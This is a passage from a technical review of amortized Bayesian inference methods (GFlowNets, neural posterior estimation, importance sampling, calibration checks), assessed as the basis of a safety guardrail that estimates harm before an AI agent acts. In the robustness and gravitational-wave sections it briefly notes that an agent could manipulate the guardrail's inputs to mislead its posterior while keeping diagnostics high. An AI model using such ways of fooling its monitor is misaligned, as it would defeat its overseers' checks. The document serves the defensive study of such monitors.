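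The experiment also shows that matching the posterior is not the same as answering accurately. PPO learned to repeat the question instead of solving it, because the original model gives repetition a high probability. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, the repetition has a log-reward of −2.39 and the correct working has −11.72. A sampler that matched this reward would write the repetition about 11,000 times as often as the correct working. In the other two examples that Hu and colleagues print, it would write the invalid text about 900 times and 2 million times as often.

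A model that usually gives the correct working therefore can't be close to the distribution that its reward defines, and a more accurate sampler would have given worse answers. Hu and colleagues attribute the good results to matching the entire distribution, which they say makes the method robust to a misspecified reward. Given these numbers, it is more likely that the results were good because training stayed near the worked solutions and rarely visited the repetitions.

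This is a serious problem for a guardrail that uses a language model as its prior and likelihood. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves inference but not the model's knowledge, so it does not address hallucination or miscalibration. They expect their conclusions to hold for models above 6 billion parameters, and a larger model might well give the correct working a higher reward. But its probabilities would still need checking. A later section describes a test of whether frontier models' probabilities are consistent with each other.

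### Successors and formal proofs

Bengio and colleagues also cite 2024 papers on language models by Song, Yu, Venkatraman and their co-authors. Venkatraman's group extended the approach to discrete diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it from left to right.

Mathematical proofs avoid part of the problem with the arithmetic task, because a proof checker won't accept a repetition as a solution. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Proof Flow*, trained a GFlowNet to write proofs in Lean, a language whose software verifies every step. They started from a 350-million-parameter prover and trained it on about 1,000 theorems. Finished proofs earned the full reward, and a second model gave partial credit to promising attempts.

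With 30 seconds of search per theorem, the GFlowNet solved more of the 20 test theorems than the original prover, but supervised fine-tuning on known proofs did as well or better. The GFlowNet peaked at nine theorems about two-thirds of the way through training, then got worse. With only 20 theorems, a difference of one or two could easily be chance. Ho and colleagues suggest that a better starting model, a better reward model and more computation would help, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

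### Reinforcement learning as posterior inference

Developers commonly fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, π_ref. The objective is to maximise

E over y from π of [r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z(x)

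Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* that π* has the form of a posterior, with the original model as the prior and exp(r / β) as the likelihood. The objective can be written in terms of π* as β × log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence from the posterior.

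PPO with this penalty therefore has the same ideal solution as a GFlowNet with the matching reward. Training can still produce different results, because PPO learns from its own recent answers, while a GFlowNet can also use answers from other sources.

Bartoldson and colleagues use this freedom to speed up training. Several processors generate answers and store them in a shared buffer while another trains the model with trajectory balance, so neither has to wait for the other. They estimate Z from about 20 answers to the same question instead of learning it with a separate network.

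They tested the system on grade-school maths problems, using a model with 1 billion parameters. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β falls to 0.004. At that value, the target distribution gives a correct solution e^250 (about 10^108) times the probability of an incorrect one that the original model considers equally probable. The target is therefore almost exactly the original model's distribution over solutions that reach the right answer, which is very close to the posterior over reasoning in Hu and colleagues' work.

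Accuracy rose from 40.3 to 54.6 per cent in 82 minutes on four A100 processors. This was nearly 50 times faster than VinePPO, the only other method with comparable accuracy. In a summarisation task with a 410-million-parameter model, a separate reward model rated the method's summaries higher 86 per cent of the time, the same rate as for PPO. So the advantage here is mostly speed, which is still valuable if inference needs a lot of exploration.

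The experiments also show a limit on training with old answers. In the summarisation task, reducing the share of draws that prioritised recent answers from 50 to 40 per cent lowered the preference rate from 82 to 67 per cent. In the maths runs, 95 per cent of the answers drawn came from the most recent batch. A buffer full of old but rare hypotheses may therefore be less useful in practice than in theory.

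### FlowRL and larger reasoning models

In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied trajectory balance to models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that write up to 8,000 tokens per answer. They argue that ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates on one dominant way of solving a problem, while their method learns to match the full distribution of rewards. Their baselines include GRPO, a popular algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same question. The table gives average percentage accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

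| Training method | Maths, 7B | Maths, 32B | Coding (LiveCodeBench), 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 22.7 | 30.7 |
| REINFORCE++ | 31.5 | 27.1 | 30.5 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 | 35.1 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 | 32.8 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 | 37.4 |

The maths models are versions of Qwen2.5, and the coding model is a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. FlowRL has the best average in every column. The advertised gains of 10 points over GRPO and 5 over PPO are for the 32B model, while the gains at 7B are between 3 and 4 points. FlowRL loses on some individual benchmarks. On the AMC 2023 competition problems, the 7B model scored 54.5 per cent, compared with 66.7 for REINFORCE++.

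Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rate how varied each model's solutions to AIME competition problems were. FlowRL's diversity score was nearly twice that of PPO, the best baseline. This supports their claim that FlowRL explores more approaches, although the score depends on another language model's ratings.

FlowRL does not sample from the posterior described above, however, even if training succeeds perfectly. Long answers made the gradients unstable, so Zhu and colleagues divided the log-probabilities in the loss by the answer's length, |y|. Setting the new loss to zero gives

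π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(|y| × (β × r̂(y) − log Z(x)))

where r̂ is the rescaled reward, and β now multiplies the reward instead of dividing it. Suppose the expression in the inner brackets is 0.01 for two equally good solutions, one with 1,000 tokens and one with 2,000. The shorter solution's original probability gets multiplied by about 22,000, and the longer one's by about 485 million. A true posterior would multiply both by the same factor.

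The reward also depends on the other answers in the batch. FlowRL generates eight answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. With β at 15, a correct answer's scaled reward is about 40 if it is the only correct one and about 6 if seven of the eight are correct. The target for the same answer therefore varies with which other answers happen to be sampled. These choices may be sensible for training a model to solve problems, but they make FlowRL weak evidence that amortized inference can produce accurate posteriors at this scale.

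### Diversity is not calibration

A more diverse sampler is less likely to miss a dangerous theory, but it can give the theories the wrong weights. For the water plant valve, a sampler that picks theories A, B and C equally often is more diverse than the correct posterior, but its estimate of the risk of harm is 0.21 instead of 0.042. A guardrail that uses this sampler could block many actions that are safe enough.

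Of the main experiments above, only the random-number test measures how closely the trained model matches a known target distribution. The others measure accuracy, preference, similarity, likelihood or diversity. Trajectory balance losses compare the model's probabilities with the rewards, but only on passages encountered during training.

Such a comparison is easier for text than for graphs because each passage can be built in only one way. For each passage, the batch test by da Silva and colleagues (see the section on GFlowNets) would need only one evaluation by the trained model and one of the reward. The batch should include passages from the original model and from people as well as from the trained model, so that it can include explanations the trained model never writes.

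## When is an amortized posterior wrong, and can the error be detected?

Training minimises average error, so an amortized estimator can do well overall and still be badly wrong on a rare data set. Suppose that one in 10,000 simulated data sets from the water plant contains an unusual vibration. Given this vibration, the dangerous theory C is 90 per cent probable and theory A 10 per cent, but the network gives C only 0.1 per cent. On all other data it returns the exact posterior. With the same harm probabilities as before, 0.60 for C and 0.01 for A, the network's estimate of the risk of opening the valve is 0.011, but the correct value is 0.54.

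The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true posterior to the network's posterior is 5.9 on the vibration data but only 0.0006 on average. If a developer tests the network on 1,000 new simulations, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none contains the vibration.

### Where the error comes from

The simplest cause of a wrong amortized posterior is inadequate training. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) lists too few simulations, a network that isn't flexible enough and poor optimisation as reasons for a bad approximation. More computation helps with all three, but accuracy improves slowly on rare inputs, because a training set of 100,000 simulations would contain only about ten examples of the vibration.

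The amortization gap is the extra error from using one shared network for all data sets instead of fitting a separate approximation to each. Suppose a developer approximates the coin's posterior after ten tosses with a bell curve. The network can move the curve's centre to suit the data but must use the same width every time. The best shared standard deviation is 0.118, whereas separate fits would use 0.139 after five heads and 0.077 after none. The shared network is therefore overconfident after five heads and underconfident after none. Its divergence from the posterior exceeds that of a separate fit by 0.03 after five heads and by 0.14 after none. More training can't close this gap, because 0.118 is the best shared value. Real networks are much more flexible, but they also use the same weights for every data set.

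A network can also fail on data outside the range of its simulations. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with ten unknowns. Each has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and is measured once with noise of the same standard deviation. The exact posterior for each unknown has a mean of half the measured value and a standard deviation of 0.71. When all ten measurements were close to 2, an NPE network trained on 1,024 simulations gave a posterior with almost zero width.

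Such data aren't very unusual. A measurement of 2 is only 1.4 standard deviations from the average, and about 3 per cent of simulated data sets lie at least as far from the centre as a data set of ten such measurements.

Misspecification is a separate problem because it makes even the exact posterior misleading. If every theory of the water plant leaves out a leaking pipe, perfect inference will still spread probability over wrong theories. Kühmichel and colleagues point out that MCMC, if it converges, at least returns the posterior for the assumed model. An amortized network may not, because its output on unfamiliar data can reflect its training simulations and architecture instead of any coherent application of Bayes' rule.

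### Overconfidence when the simulator is right

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, measured how often inference goes wrong when the simulator is exactly right. They used seven simulators, including models of an epidemic, a queue, streams of stars and colliding black holes. For each one, they trained five networks at each training-set size, from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations, and tested them on at least 5,000 new simulations. They called an estimator overconfident if, for example, its 90 per cent regions contained the true parameters less than 90 per cent of the time.

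In one benchmark study, every method tested, including neural posterior estimation (NPE) and approximate Bayesian computation, was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was usually worse with few simulations, but running many didn't reliably remove it. The researchers inferred at most three parameters per problem and expected similar or worse results with more.

Amortized methods tended to be less overconfident than methods that fit one data set at a time, despite the amortization gap. Hermans and colleagues suggest that some of the one-at-a-time methods, which choose new simulations using their current posterior, can wrongly rule out a region early and then stop simulating there. Averaging the posteriors of five networks also reduced overconfidence, but some averages were still overconfident.

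The same group has developed several remedies since those 2021 results. *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation* (2022) constrains the training of a classifier-based estimator, which tends to widen its posteriors. Delaunoy's thesis also covers Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible settings of the network's weights. Even with only about ten simulations, these were cautious or only slightly overconfident. However, they sometimes needed a few orders of magnitude more simulations than ordinary networks to become as informative. Weakening the prior on the weights reduced the number of simulations needed, but also removed some of the protection against overconfidence. Neither remedy guarantees that a posterior won't be overconfident.

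### One bad reaction time

Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024), in *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, studied amortized inference when a few observations don't come from the assumed model. They used the drift diffusion model of quick decisions, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries. The model also includes a non-decision time for seeing the stimulus and pressing the key.

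On clean simulated data, the network was about as accurate as MCMC, with a typical error in the rate of evidence accumulation of 0.113, compared with 0.115 for MCMC. But adding one response of under a second to 200 ordinary ones lowered the estimated non-decision time and increased the estimated distance between the boundaries.

Part of this distortion comes from the model. The non-decision time has to be shorter than the fastest response, so one accidental key press would distort the exact posterior too. But when Wu and colleagues added more responses of 0.01 seconds, the network's average estimate of the non-decision time became negative. Negative values are impossible under the model, so the network must also have introduced error.

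In a simpler test, the network estimated the mean of a normal distribution and matched the exact answer even with extreme outliers. Adding a value of 100 to 20 ordinary measurements moved both the exact posterior mean and the network's estimate by about 4.5. Switching to MCMC would not have helped, because the assumed model did not account for outliers.

Input errors can also be deliberate. According to Delaunoy, Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke showed in 2023 that small, carefully chosen changes to the data can drastically change an amortized posterior. This matters for a guardrail if the agent it checks can influence the guardrail's inputs.

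### Checks on simulated data

Simulation-based calibration tests whether a network's posteriors have the right location and width on average:

1. Draw a parameter θ* from the prior and simulate a data set from it.
2. Give the data to the network and take, say, 100 draws from its posterior.
3. Count how many draws are smaller than θ*. This count is the rank of θ*.
4. Repeat with many new simulations and plot a histogram of the ranks.

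If the network's posterior is exact, θ* and the network's draws come from the same distribution, so all ranks from 0 to 100 are equally likely and the histogram is flat. Suppose the true posteriors are bell curves and the network's approximations have the right centres but half the width. About 20 per cent of the ranks then fall in the lowest twentieth of the range and another 20 per cent in the highest twentieth, so the histogram is U-shaped.

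Delaunoy ran this check on four methods that infer gravity and air resistance from the time a feather takes to fall, using 1,000 simulated data sets. The check rejected three of them at the 1 per cent level. NPE failed most clearly, with a p-value of 0.00003, while neural ratio estimation, a classifier-based method, passed with 0.22. But NPE gave the true parameters a higher average log-density than neural ratio estimation did (1.55 against 0.90), so it was closer to the exact posterior by Kullback–Leibler divergence. A low p-value means the test clearly detected an error, which may still be small. Delaunoy also ranked only the product of the two unknowns, so the test could miss errors in the posterior's trade-off between them.

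Expected coverage is the measure that Hermans and colleagues used:

1. Simulate many pairs of parameters and data.
2. For each data set, find the smallest region that holds 90 per cent of the network's posterior.
3. Count how often the region contains the true parameters, and compare the result with 90 per cent.
4. Repeat for other percentages.

In the example with half-width bell curves, the 90 per cent regions contain the truth only 59 per cent of the time. *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation* shows that this coverage check is a special case of simulation-based calibration, and the two miss similar errors. A network that ignores the data and always returns the prior passes both checks. Opposite errors can also cancel. If the 90 per cent regions contain the truth 80 per cent of the time on half the data sets and always on the other half, the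 average is still 90 per cent.

Amortization saves a lot of computation here too. In tests by Hermans and colleagues, evaluating one amortized method took about 200 processor-days, compared with 2,800 for a method that had to start again for each data set.

### Checks on the observed data

A posterior predictive check uses the actual observation:

1. Give the observed data to the network and draw parameters from its posterior.
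2. Simulate a new data set from each draw.
3. Compare the simulated data with the observed data, for example by their averages and extremes.

If the simulations look very different from the observed data, either the network or the simulator is wrong, and the check alone can't show which. A guardrail could run the check before an action if the simulator is fast enough. But the check is poor at detecting theories the network has left out. If the network drops theory C from the valve example, simulations from A and B can still look just like the observed data, because those theories fit the data better than C does.

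An out-of-distribution test checks whether the observed data are unlike any in training. A summary network compresses each data set into a short list of numbers. The developer stores these summaries for many simulated data sets and measures how far the summary of the observed data lies from them. If this distance is greater than it is for, say, 99 per cent of the simulated data sets, the system raises an alarm. The test usually takes only one pass through the summary network and a distance calculation, so it can easily run before every action.

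The threshold is hard to choose. A 1 per cent false-alarm rate means two or three false alarms an hour for an agent that takes four actions a minute. That threshold would still miss the data that made the network's posterior collapse in the problem with ten measurements, because those data are within the 98 per cent of simulations nearest the centre and the alarm flags only the farthest 1 per cent. The summary network can also discard the feature that makes the data unusual, because it learns to keep only what was useful for inference in the simulations.

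### Calibration for the data at hand

Ideally, a developer would know whether a network is calibrated on data like the current observation. Delaunoy describes a local coverage test by Zhao and colleagues (2021), which trains a second model to predict from the data whether the first network's region contains the true parameters. Once trained, this model could give a warning at decision time. But the second model can also make errors, and it needs enough similar examples to train on. A million simulations would contain only about 100 with the vibration.

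Another option is to simulate only from parameters that could plausibly have produced the observed data. A 2021 method by Miller and colleagues restricts the prior to this smaller range, then trains and tests the network on simulations from it. The test is more relevant to the observed data, but the network no longer works for data from outside that range. A guardrail using this method would need its network retrained whenever the observations moved out of range.

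Conformal prediction adjusts the size of the network's regions using a set of fresh simulations. It is the only method Delaunoy discusses that guarantees coverage with a finite number of simulations, but the guarantee is for the average over data sets. Vovk proved in 2012 that when the data are continuous, no method can guarantee the right coverage for every data set without assumptions about their distribution. So the regions could contain the truth 90 per cent of the time overall and still miss theory C whenever the vibration occurs.

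| Check | What it tests | Can it run at decision time? | Important errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation-based calibration | Average over simulations | No, only in advance | Rare errors, errors that cancel |
| Expected coverage | Average over simulations | No, only in advance | Rare errors, errors that cancel |
| Local coverage test | Simulations similar to the observed data | Yes, after training a second model | Errors where similar simulations are scarce |
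| Posterior predictive check | The observed data | Yes, if the simulator is fast | Dropped theories |
| Out-of-distribution test | The observed data | Yes | Errors on data that look normal |

The calibration and coverage checks all assume the simulator is correct, so they can't detect errors in the simulator itself. In 2024, Wehenkel and colleagues proposed correcting the posterior using real observations with known parameters, for example from more expensive measurements. To use this correction, a guardrail would need real cases in which someone later established which theory was true, and few such cases may exist for rare kinds of harm.

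### Training on imperfect data

Developers can instead include the differences between simulation and reality in training. Wu and colleagues trained new networks on simulations in which about 10 per cent of the responses were outliers. The network trained with outliers from a heavy-tailed distribution gave reasonable estimates until about 25 per cent of the responses in one condition were extreme, whereas the original network's estimates had broken down with a single extreme response.

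This protection made the network less precise on clean data. Wu and colleagues report a 12 to 24 per cent loss of accuracy, depending on the parameter, and posterior variances roughly 1.4 to 1.8 times as large. The protection also depended on which outliers were used in training. When the training outliers were spread evenly between 0 and 20 seconds, the network was most robust to very slow responses but broke down early with very fast ones.

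The method also helped on real data from three people who judged whether images were bright or dark. The robust network gave similar estimates whether or not the researchers removed outliers first. On the raw data, its estimates also showed that people needed less evidence when told to respond quickly, as psychologists would expect, while the standard network's estimates did not. These results are encouraging, but they come from only three people, whose true parameters are unknown.

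Huang, Lee and He (2026), in *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation*, applied the same idea to small medical studies that borrow data from older ones. They simulated pairs of studies that differed in their patients, their outcomes or both. When the outcomes differed strongly, the network had as little as one fifth of the bias of the best classical method. On real Alzheimer's data, it recovered the later study's level of risk, though Huang and colleagues do not claim greater precision.

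The approximation is valid only for the range of mismatches covered by the simulator. Training on simulated mismatches accounts for some differences that would otherwise be unexpected, but the developer still has to think of them in advance.

### Self-consistency on real data

Mishra and colleagues leave the model unchanged and add real data to the training, without needing to know the true parameters. They use a rearrangement of Bayes' rule:

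P(D) = P(θ) × P(D | θ) / P(θ | D)

The left side doesn't depend on θ, so the right side must have the same value for every θ. With the valve's relative likelihoods of 14, 5 and 1, the right side is 6.67 for all three theories. If a network instead gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the values are 5.8, 11.1 and 6.7. The self-consistency loss is the variance of the logarithms of these values. Training minimises this loss on real data together with the usual NPE loss on simulations.

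In the problem with ten measurements, Mishra and colleagues added 32 unlabelled data sets centred on 3, and the posterior became almost exact, even for observations well beyond 3. Four were enough for a clear improvement, but the added data had to differ from the simulations.

They also modelled air travel from 15 European countries to the United States, using 1,024 simulations and real data from eight of the countries. The new network agreed closely with MCMC for all but one country, whereas standard NPE was far off for many. This is good evidence that the method works on real data, including data from countries it wasn't trained on. But agreement with MCMC only shows that the network recovered the posterior for the assumed model. If an accidental key press distorts that posterior, a self-consistent network will reproduce the distortion.

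In a third test, on a model of a nerve cell, the method reduced prediction bias for almost all of 1,000 data sets outside the simulated range. The unlabelled data came from the same simulator with a wider range of parameters, so this test is weaker evidence of how the method handles differences between simulation and reality.

The method works best when the likelihood has a formula. If a second network has to learn the likelihood, the self-consistency loss alone can't identify the correct posterior. This loss is zero, for example, if the posterior network always returns the prior and the likelihood network gives every parameter the same likelihood. The NPE loss and a similar loss for the likelihood help prevent this. Mishra and colleagues still found improvements with learned likelihoods, but the errors were larger. Training also needs fast density calculations, which makes flow-matching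 and diffusion models less practical.

Dropped theories are a more serious problem for safety. In all their experiments, Mishra and colleagues computed the variance over draws from the network's current posterior. If the network almost never draws theory C, its error on C barely affects the loss. The same problem arises when a GFlowNet is trained only on its own samples. Mishra and colleagues mention drawing from the prior instead, but when there are very many theories, those draws would rarely include the few that matter.

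A system with a usable likelihood can also compute these values for the observed data at run time. Kühmichel and colleagues note that their spread measures the approximation error. This is one of the few checks that compare the network's posterior with the assumed model's posterior for the observed data, but it too will miss theory C if none of the draws include it. The same values, up to a constant, are the importance weights that the next section uses to correct the network's draws.

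## How can MCMC correct or assist an amortized estimate?

If a developer can evaluate the prior and the likelihood, she can compute the correct probability, up to a constant, of any theory the network samples and compare it with the probability the network assigns. She can use this comparison to correct the network's output at run time or to train the network better beforehand. She can also skip the trained posterior and run a Monte Carlo method on every query, as several recent papers on language models do.

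### Importance weights

Importance sampling draws theories from the network and gives each draw a weight:

w(τ) = P(τ) × P(D | τ) / q(τ | D)

The weight is large when the network gives a theory too little probability. To estimate a risk, we multiply each draw's harm probability by its weight, add up the results and divide by the total weight. We don't need to know the evidence, because dividing by it would rescale every weight equally. The average weight is an estimate of the evidence.

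Suppose a network gives the three valve theories probabilities of 0.745, 0.25 and 0.005, when the correct posterior is 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. After rescaling, the weights are about 0.94, 1 and 10. The estimated risk of opening the valve is 0.015 without the weights, but with them it approaches the correct value of 0.042 as the number of draws grows.

The effective sample size is roughly the number of exact posterior draws that the weighted draws are worth:

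n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In this example, the effective sample size is highest when the draws miss theory C, the dangerous one. It averages about 71 per cent of the draws, but 100 draws miss C about 61 per cent of the time, and reweighting can't restore a theory that the network never drew. When C is missing, the other weights are all close to 1, so the effective sample size is 99.9 out of 100, while the estimated risk is 0.013. If C is drawn once, the effective sample size falls to about 57 and the estimated risk rises to 0.069.

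The effective sample size also doesn't depend on the quantity we want to estimate. The risk depends mostly on theory C, so we need about 9,500 weighted draws to estimate the risk as precisely as we could with 1,000 exact draws.

One remedy is to take some draws from the prior. If one in ten comes from there, the chance of missing theory C in 100 draws falls from 61 to 2 per cent. This works only because there are so few theories, and the self-consistency loss has the same limitation.

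Importance sampling also becomes less efficient as the number of unknowns grows. Suppose the posterior is a bell curve for each unknown and the network's estimate is 20 per cent too wide in each. The efficiency, which is the effective sample size divided by the number of draws, is 95 per cent for one unknown, 43 per cent for 17 and 0.7 per cent for 100. For 1,000 unknowns, it is about 5 × 10^-22.

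An estimate that is too wide is still better than one that is too narrow, so networks trained on the forward divergence have an advantage. Ko and Domke compared draws from AFIN, which they trained this way, with draws from variational fits that minimised the reverse divergence. After reweighting, AFIN had lower errors and took less total time on problems with mixed likelihoods and on those with 16 unknowns and one observation. On the other problems, the final errors were similar. When there were more unknowns than AFIN had trained on, reweighting improved its estimates of the means but worsened those of the covariances.

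### The Pareto diagnostic

The effective sample size can mislead if very large weights are possible but haven't been drawn yet. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling (PSIS) checks for signs of this by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights so far. It then replaces those weights with smoothed values from the fit. The fitted shape parameter, k̂, measures how heavy the tail is. With more than 2,000 draws, *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* treats the results as reliable if k̂ is at most 0.7. Above that, the number of draws needed for a reliable estimate soon becomes impractical.

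If the posterior is bell-shaped and the network's curve has a fraction s of the correct width, the true value of k is 1 − s². The half-width curves from the last section have a k of 0.75, so the diagnostic should reject them, given enough draws to estimate k well. Curves with 80 per cent of the correct width have a k of 0.36 and should pass.

However, k̂ also depends only on the theories the network draws. If the network gives theory C a probability of one in a million, 2,000 draws will miss it 99.8 per cent of the time, and the weights will look nearly perfect.

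### Network proposals in Metropolis–Hastings

A Markov chain can use the network as its source of proposals. Hastings's correction for uneven proposals then turns the acceptance rule into a ratio of importance weights:

probability of moving from τ to τ′ = min(1, w(τ′) / w(τ))

In the valve example, a chain at A always accepts a proposal of C. A chain at C accepts a proposal of A with probability 0.094 and a proposal of B with probability 0.1, so it stays at C for about ten steps on average. The network proposes C only once in 200 steps, but because each stay is long, the chain spends 5 per cent of its time at C in the long run.

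A short run of the chain has the same problem as importance sampling, since a hundred proposals will miss C 61 per cent of the time. But the chain can also alternate the network's proposals with small local changes. The proposals move it between the modes the network has learned, and the local changes correct the details within each mode.

### A workflow with three stages

*Amortized Bayesian Workflow* combines these methods so that most data sets never need MCMC:

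1. The network returns 2,000 draws for a data set. An out-of-distribution test compares the data with the training simulations. If the data are no more unusual than 95 per cent of the simulations, the workflow accepts the draws.
2. Otherwise, PSIS reweights the draws. The workflow accepts the result if k̂ is at most 0.7.
3. If PSIS fails, 2,048 parallel chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo start from the network's draws. The workflow accepts their output if a convergence measure, which compares differences between groups of chains with differences within them, is below 1.01.

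The researchers tested the workflow on four problems. Two use simulated data. One of these fits a distribution of extreme values with three unknowns, and the other fits a regression with ten unknowns to yes-or-no outcomes. The remaining two problems use real data: 8,526 sets of measurements of how well mice detect a stimulus, and the response times of 15,000 people in an online psychology test. The last two columns compare the workflow's total time, including training, with the estimated time for running MCMC on every data set.

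| Problem | Settled by the network | Settled by PSIS | Settled by MCMC | Unresolved | Workflow | MCMC only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 52.3% | 35.7% | 8.7% | 3.3% | 15 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Yes-or-no regression | 95.2% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0% | 5 minutes | 11 hours |
| Mouse perception | 84.6% | 14.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 37 minutes | 37 hours |
| Human decisions | 90.0% | 5.5% | 3.7% | 0.8% | 11 hours | 193 hours |
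| All 34,526 data sets | 89.1% | 8.2% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 12 hours | 10 days |

The workflow took half a day of GPU time instead of about ten days. MCMC produced the final estimates for only 2.2 per cent of the data sets but took nearly 80 per cent of the workflow's time.

The share of data sets that the network handled on its own depends heavily on the test data. For the extreme-value problem, the researchers simulated data from a prior twice as wide as the training prior, so the test flagged almost half of the data sets. In the regression problem, all the data came from the training distribution. The 4.8 per cent it flagged there were false alarms, about as many as a 5 per cent threshold should produce.

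The workflow's main weakness is that it accepts 89 per cent of the posteriors without comparing them with the likelihood. The researchers compared up to 100 data sets from each stage with long MCMC runs. The draws accepted directly from the network were good for most data sets but less accurate than those from PSIS or MCMC, and some data sets that looked ordinary had poor posteriors. The rare vibration described in the last section could cause this kind of error.

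A more cautious version would use PSIS on every data set. In the human decision problem, PSIS took about 1.9 seconds per data set, so this would add about seven hours to the 11-hour total. Some of the newly checked data sets would fail and need MCMC, but the total would probably still be well below 193 hours. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* suggests this version for high-stakes work, and suggests using the network with only the out-of-distribution test when decisions can't wait. A guardrail's decisions are high-stakes and can't wait, so neither suggestion fits well.

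Draws that fail PSIS can still be good starting points for MCMC. In tests on 20 data sets from each problem whose draws had failed, starting from the network's draws shortened warm-up in the extreme-value and human decision problems and made little difference in the regression. For the mouse data, random starting points were faster at first.

These starting points don't solve the problem of separated modes. If the chains can't cross from one mode to another, each mode keeps the share of chains that the network gave it. In the valve example, about 0.5 per cent of the chains would start at theory C and stay there, instead of the correct 5 per cent. If no chain starts at C, the chains can still agree with each other and pass the convergence check.

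### Gravitational waves

Astronomers have used neural networks with importance sampling for time-sensitive analysis of gravitational waves, which detectors on Earth pick up from colliding black holes and neutron stars. A physical model gives the likelihood of the signal for any set of masses, spins, positions and other unknowns.

In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2022), Dax, Green and colleagues analysed 42 black hole mergers, each with 15 unknowns. They drew 100,000 samples per merger from a network called DINGO and computed an importance weight for each sample. The median efficiency was 10.9 per cent with one model of the waves and 4.4 per cent with another that needs more computation.

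Computing the weights took most of the time, because each one requires a simulated wave. DINGO can produce rough draws in about 20 seconds, but the corrected results took up to an hour with the faster wave model and about ten hours with the slower one, using one GPU and 64 CPU cores. Standard samplers would need several months per merger with the slower model.

The correction worked well where the researchers could check it. For one merger, the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence from MCMC on any single parameter fell from 0.053 to 0.0022. Astronomers treat two posteriors as indistinguishable when the divergence is below about 0.002.

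Low efficiency also exposed bad inputs. The efficiency fell to about 0.001 per cent on a burst of detector noise with no signal, and to about 0.01 per cent on data the researchers had altered to mislead the network. This is encouraging for a guardrail whose inputs an agent might manipulate, although an attacker who knew about the check might still look for inputs that mislead the network while keeping the efficiency high.

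Dax and colleagues also claim too much when they say that training on the forward divergence ensures that their method won't miss secondary modes. The divergence is infinite only if the network gives part of the posterior zero probability, and a network can give theory C a probability of 0.005 with little increase in the divergence. They themselves report that the network's posterior occasionally had tails that were too light, which made the estimated evidence too low when there were few draws.

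Neutron star mergers are more urgent because they can also emit light that fades quickly, so astronomers need to know soon where to point their telescopes. In 2017, they found the light from one merger 11 hours after the gravitational signal. *Real-time gravitational-wave inference for binary neutron stars using machine learning* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that estimated all 17 unknowns of such a merger in about one second, including the time to compute the importance weights. The fastest comparable method needed two hours. The network also reduced the area of sky to search by a median of 30 per cent compared with a quick approximate method that only locates the source.

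Several changes made this speed possible. The researchers first estimate the chirp mass, a combination of the two stars' masses that determines how the signal's frequency rises. They use this estimate to remove most of the signal's oscillations, which lets them compress the data about a hundredfold. The network also receives the estimate as an input, so it only has to cover a narrow range of masses. With faster likelihood code, average efficiencies of 31 to 48.5 per cent were enough to produce 10,000 effective draws in a second on an H100 GPU.

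This is the best evidence that a corrected posterior can meet a tight deadline. But the physics is unusually well understood, and the researchers designed the compression for this kind of signal. A general model of an AI system's environment would have neither advantage.

The correction time can also vary greatly between data sets. In *BilbyFlow*, Pinchbeck, Thrane and colleagues (2026) corrected a network's posteriors for 38 black hole mergers. The network produces thousands of draws in about a second. For 29 mergers, the efficiency (effective draws per weight computed) was above 1 per cent, and computing the corrected posterior took between 3 minutes and 1.5 hours. For the other nine, it took up to 35 hours. At an efficiency of 1 per cent, 10,000 effective draws require a million weights, and at 0.01 per cent they require 100 million. A guardrail with a fixed deadline would therefore need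 a rule for what to do when the correction doesn't finish in time.

### Finding good theories during training

MCMC can also search for high-scoring theories before deployment, so that the network can train on them. The chains don't need to converge for this. Because GFlowNets can train on paths from any source, the examples don't need to come in the right proportions either. If half of the examples are theory A and half are theory C, a GFlowNet can still learn the correct ratio of 14 to 1. A network trained to imitate the examples would give each theory 50 per cent.

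Local search GFlowNets (Kim et al., 2023) undo the last few steps in building an object and rebuild it with the current policy. They keep the better of the two versions or choose between them with a Metropolis–Hastings rule, and train on the results. Suppose it takes twenty yes-or-no choices to build theory C, and the search has found a theory that differs from C only in the last three. Rebuilding those three at random produces C one time in eight, compared with about one in a million for building all twenty at random.

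Sendera and colleagues used a similar method for diffusion samplers in 2024. Markov chains that follow the gradient of the score improve the sampler's outputs, and a replay buffer stores the improved outputs for training. Adaptive teachers replace the chain with a second network that searches for the main sampler's large errors, much like the loss-guided method in the section on GFlowNets.

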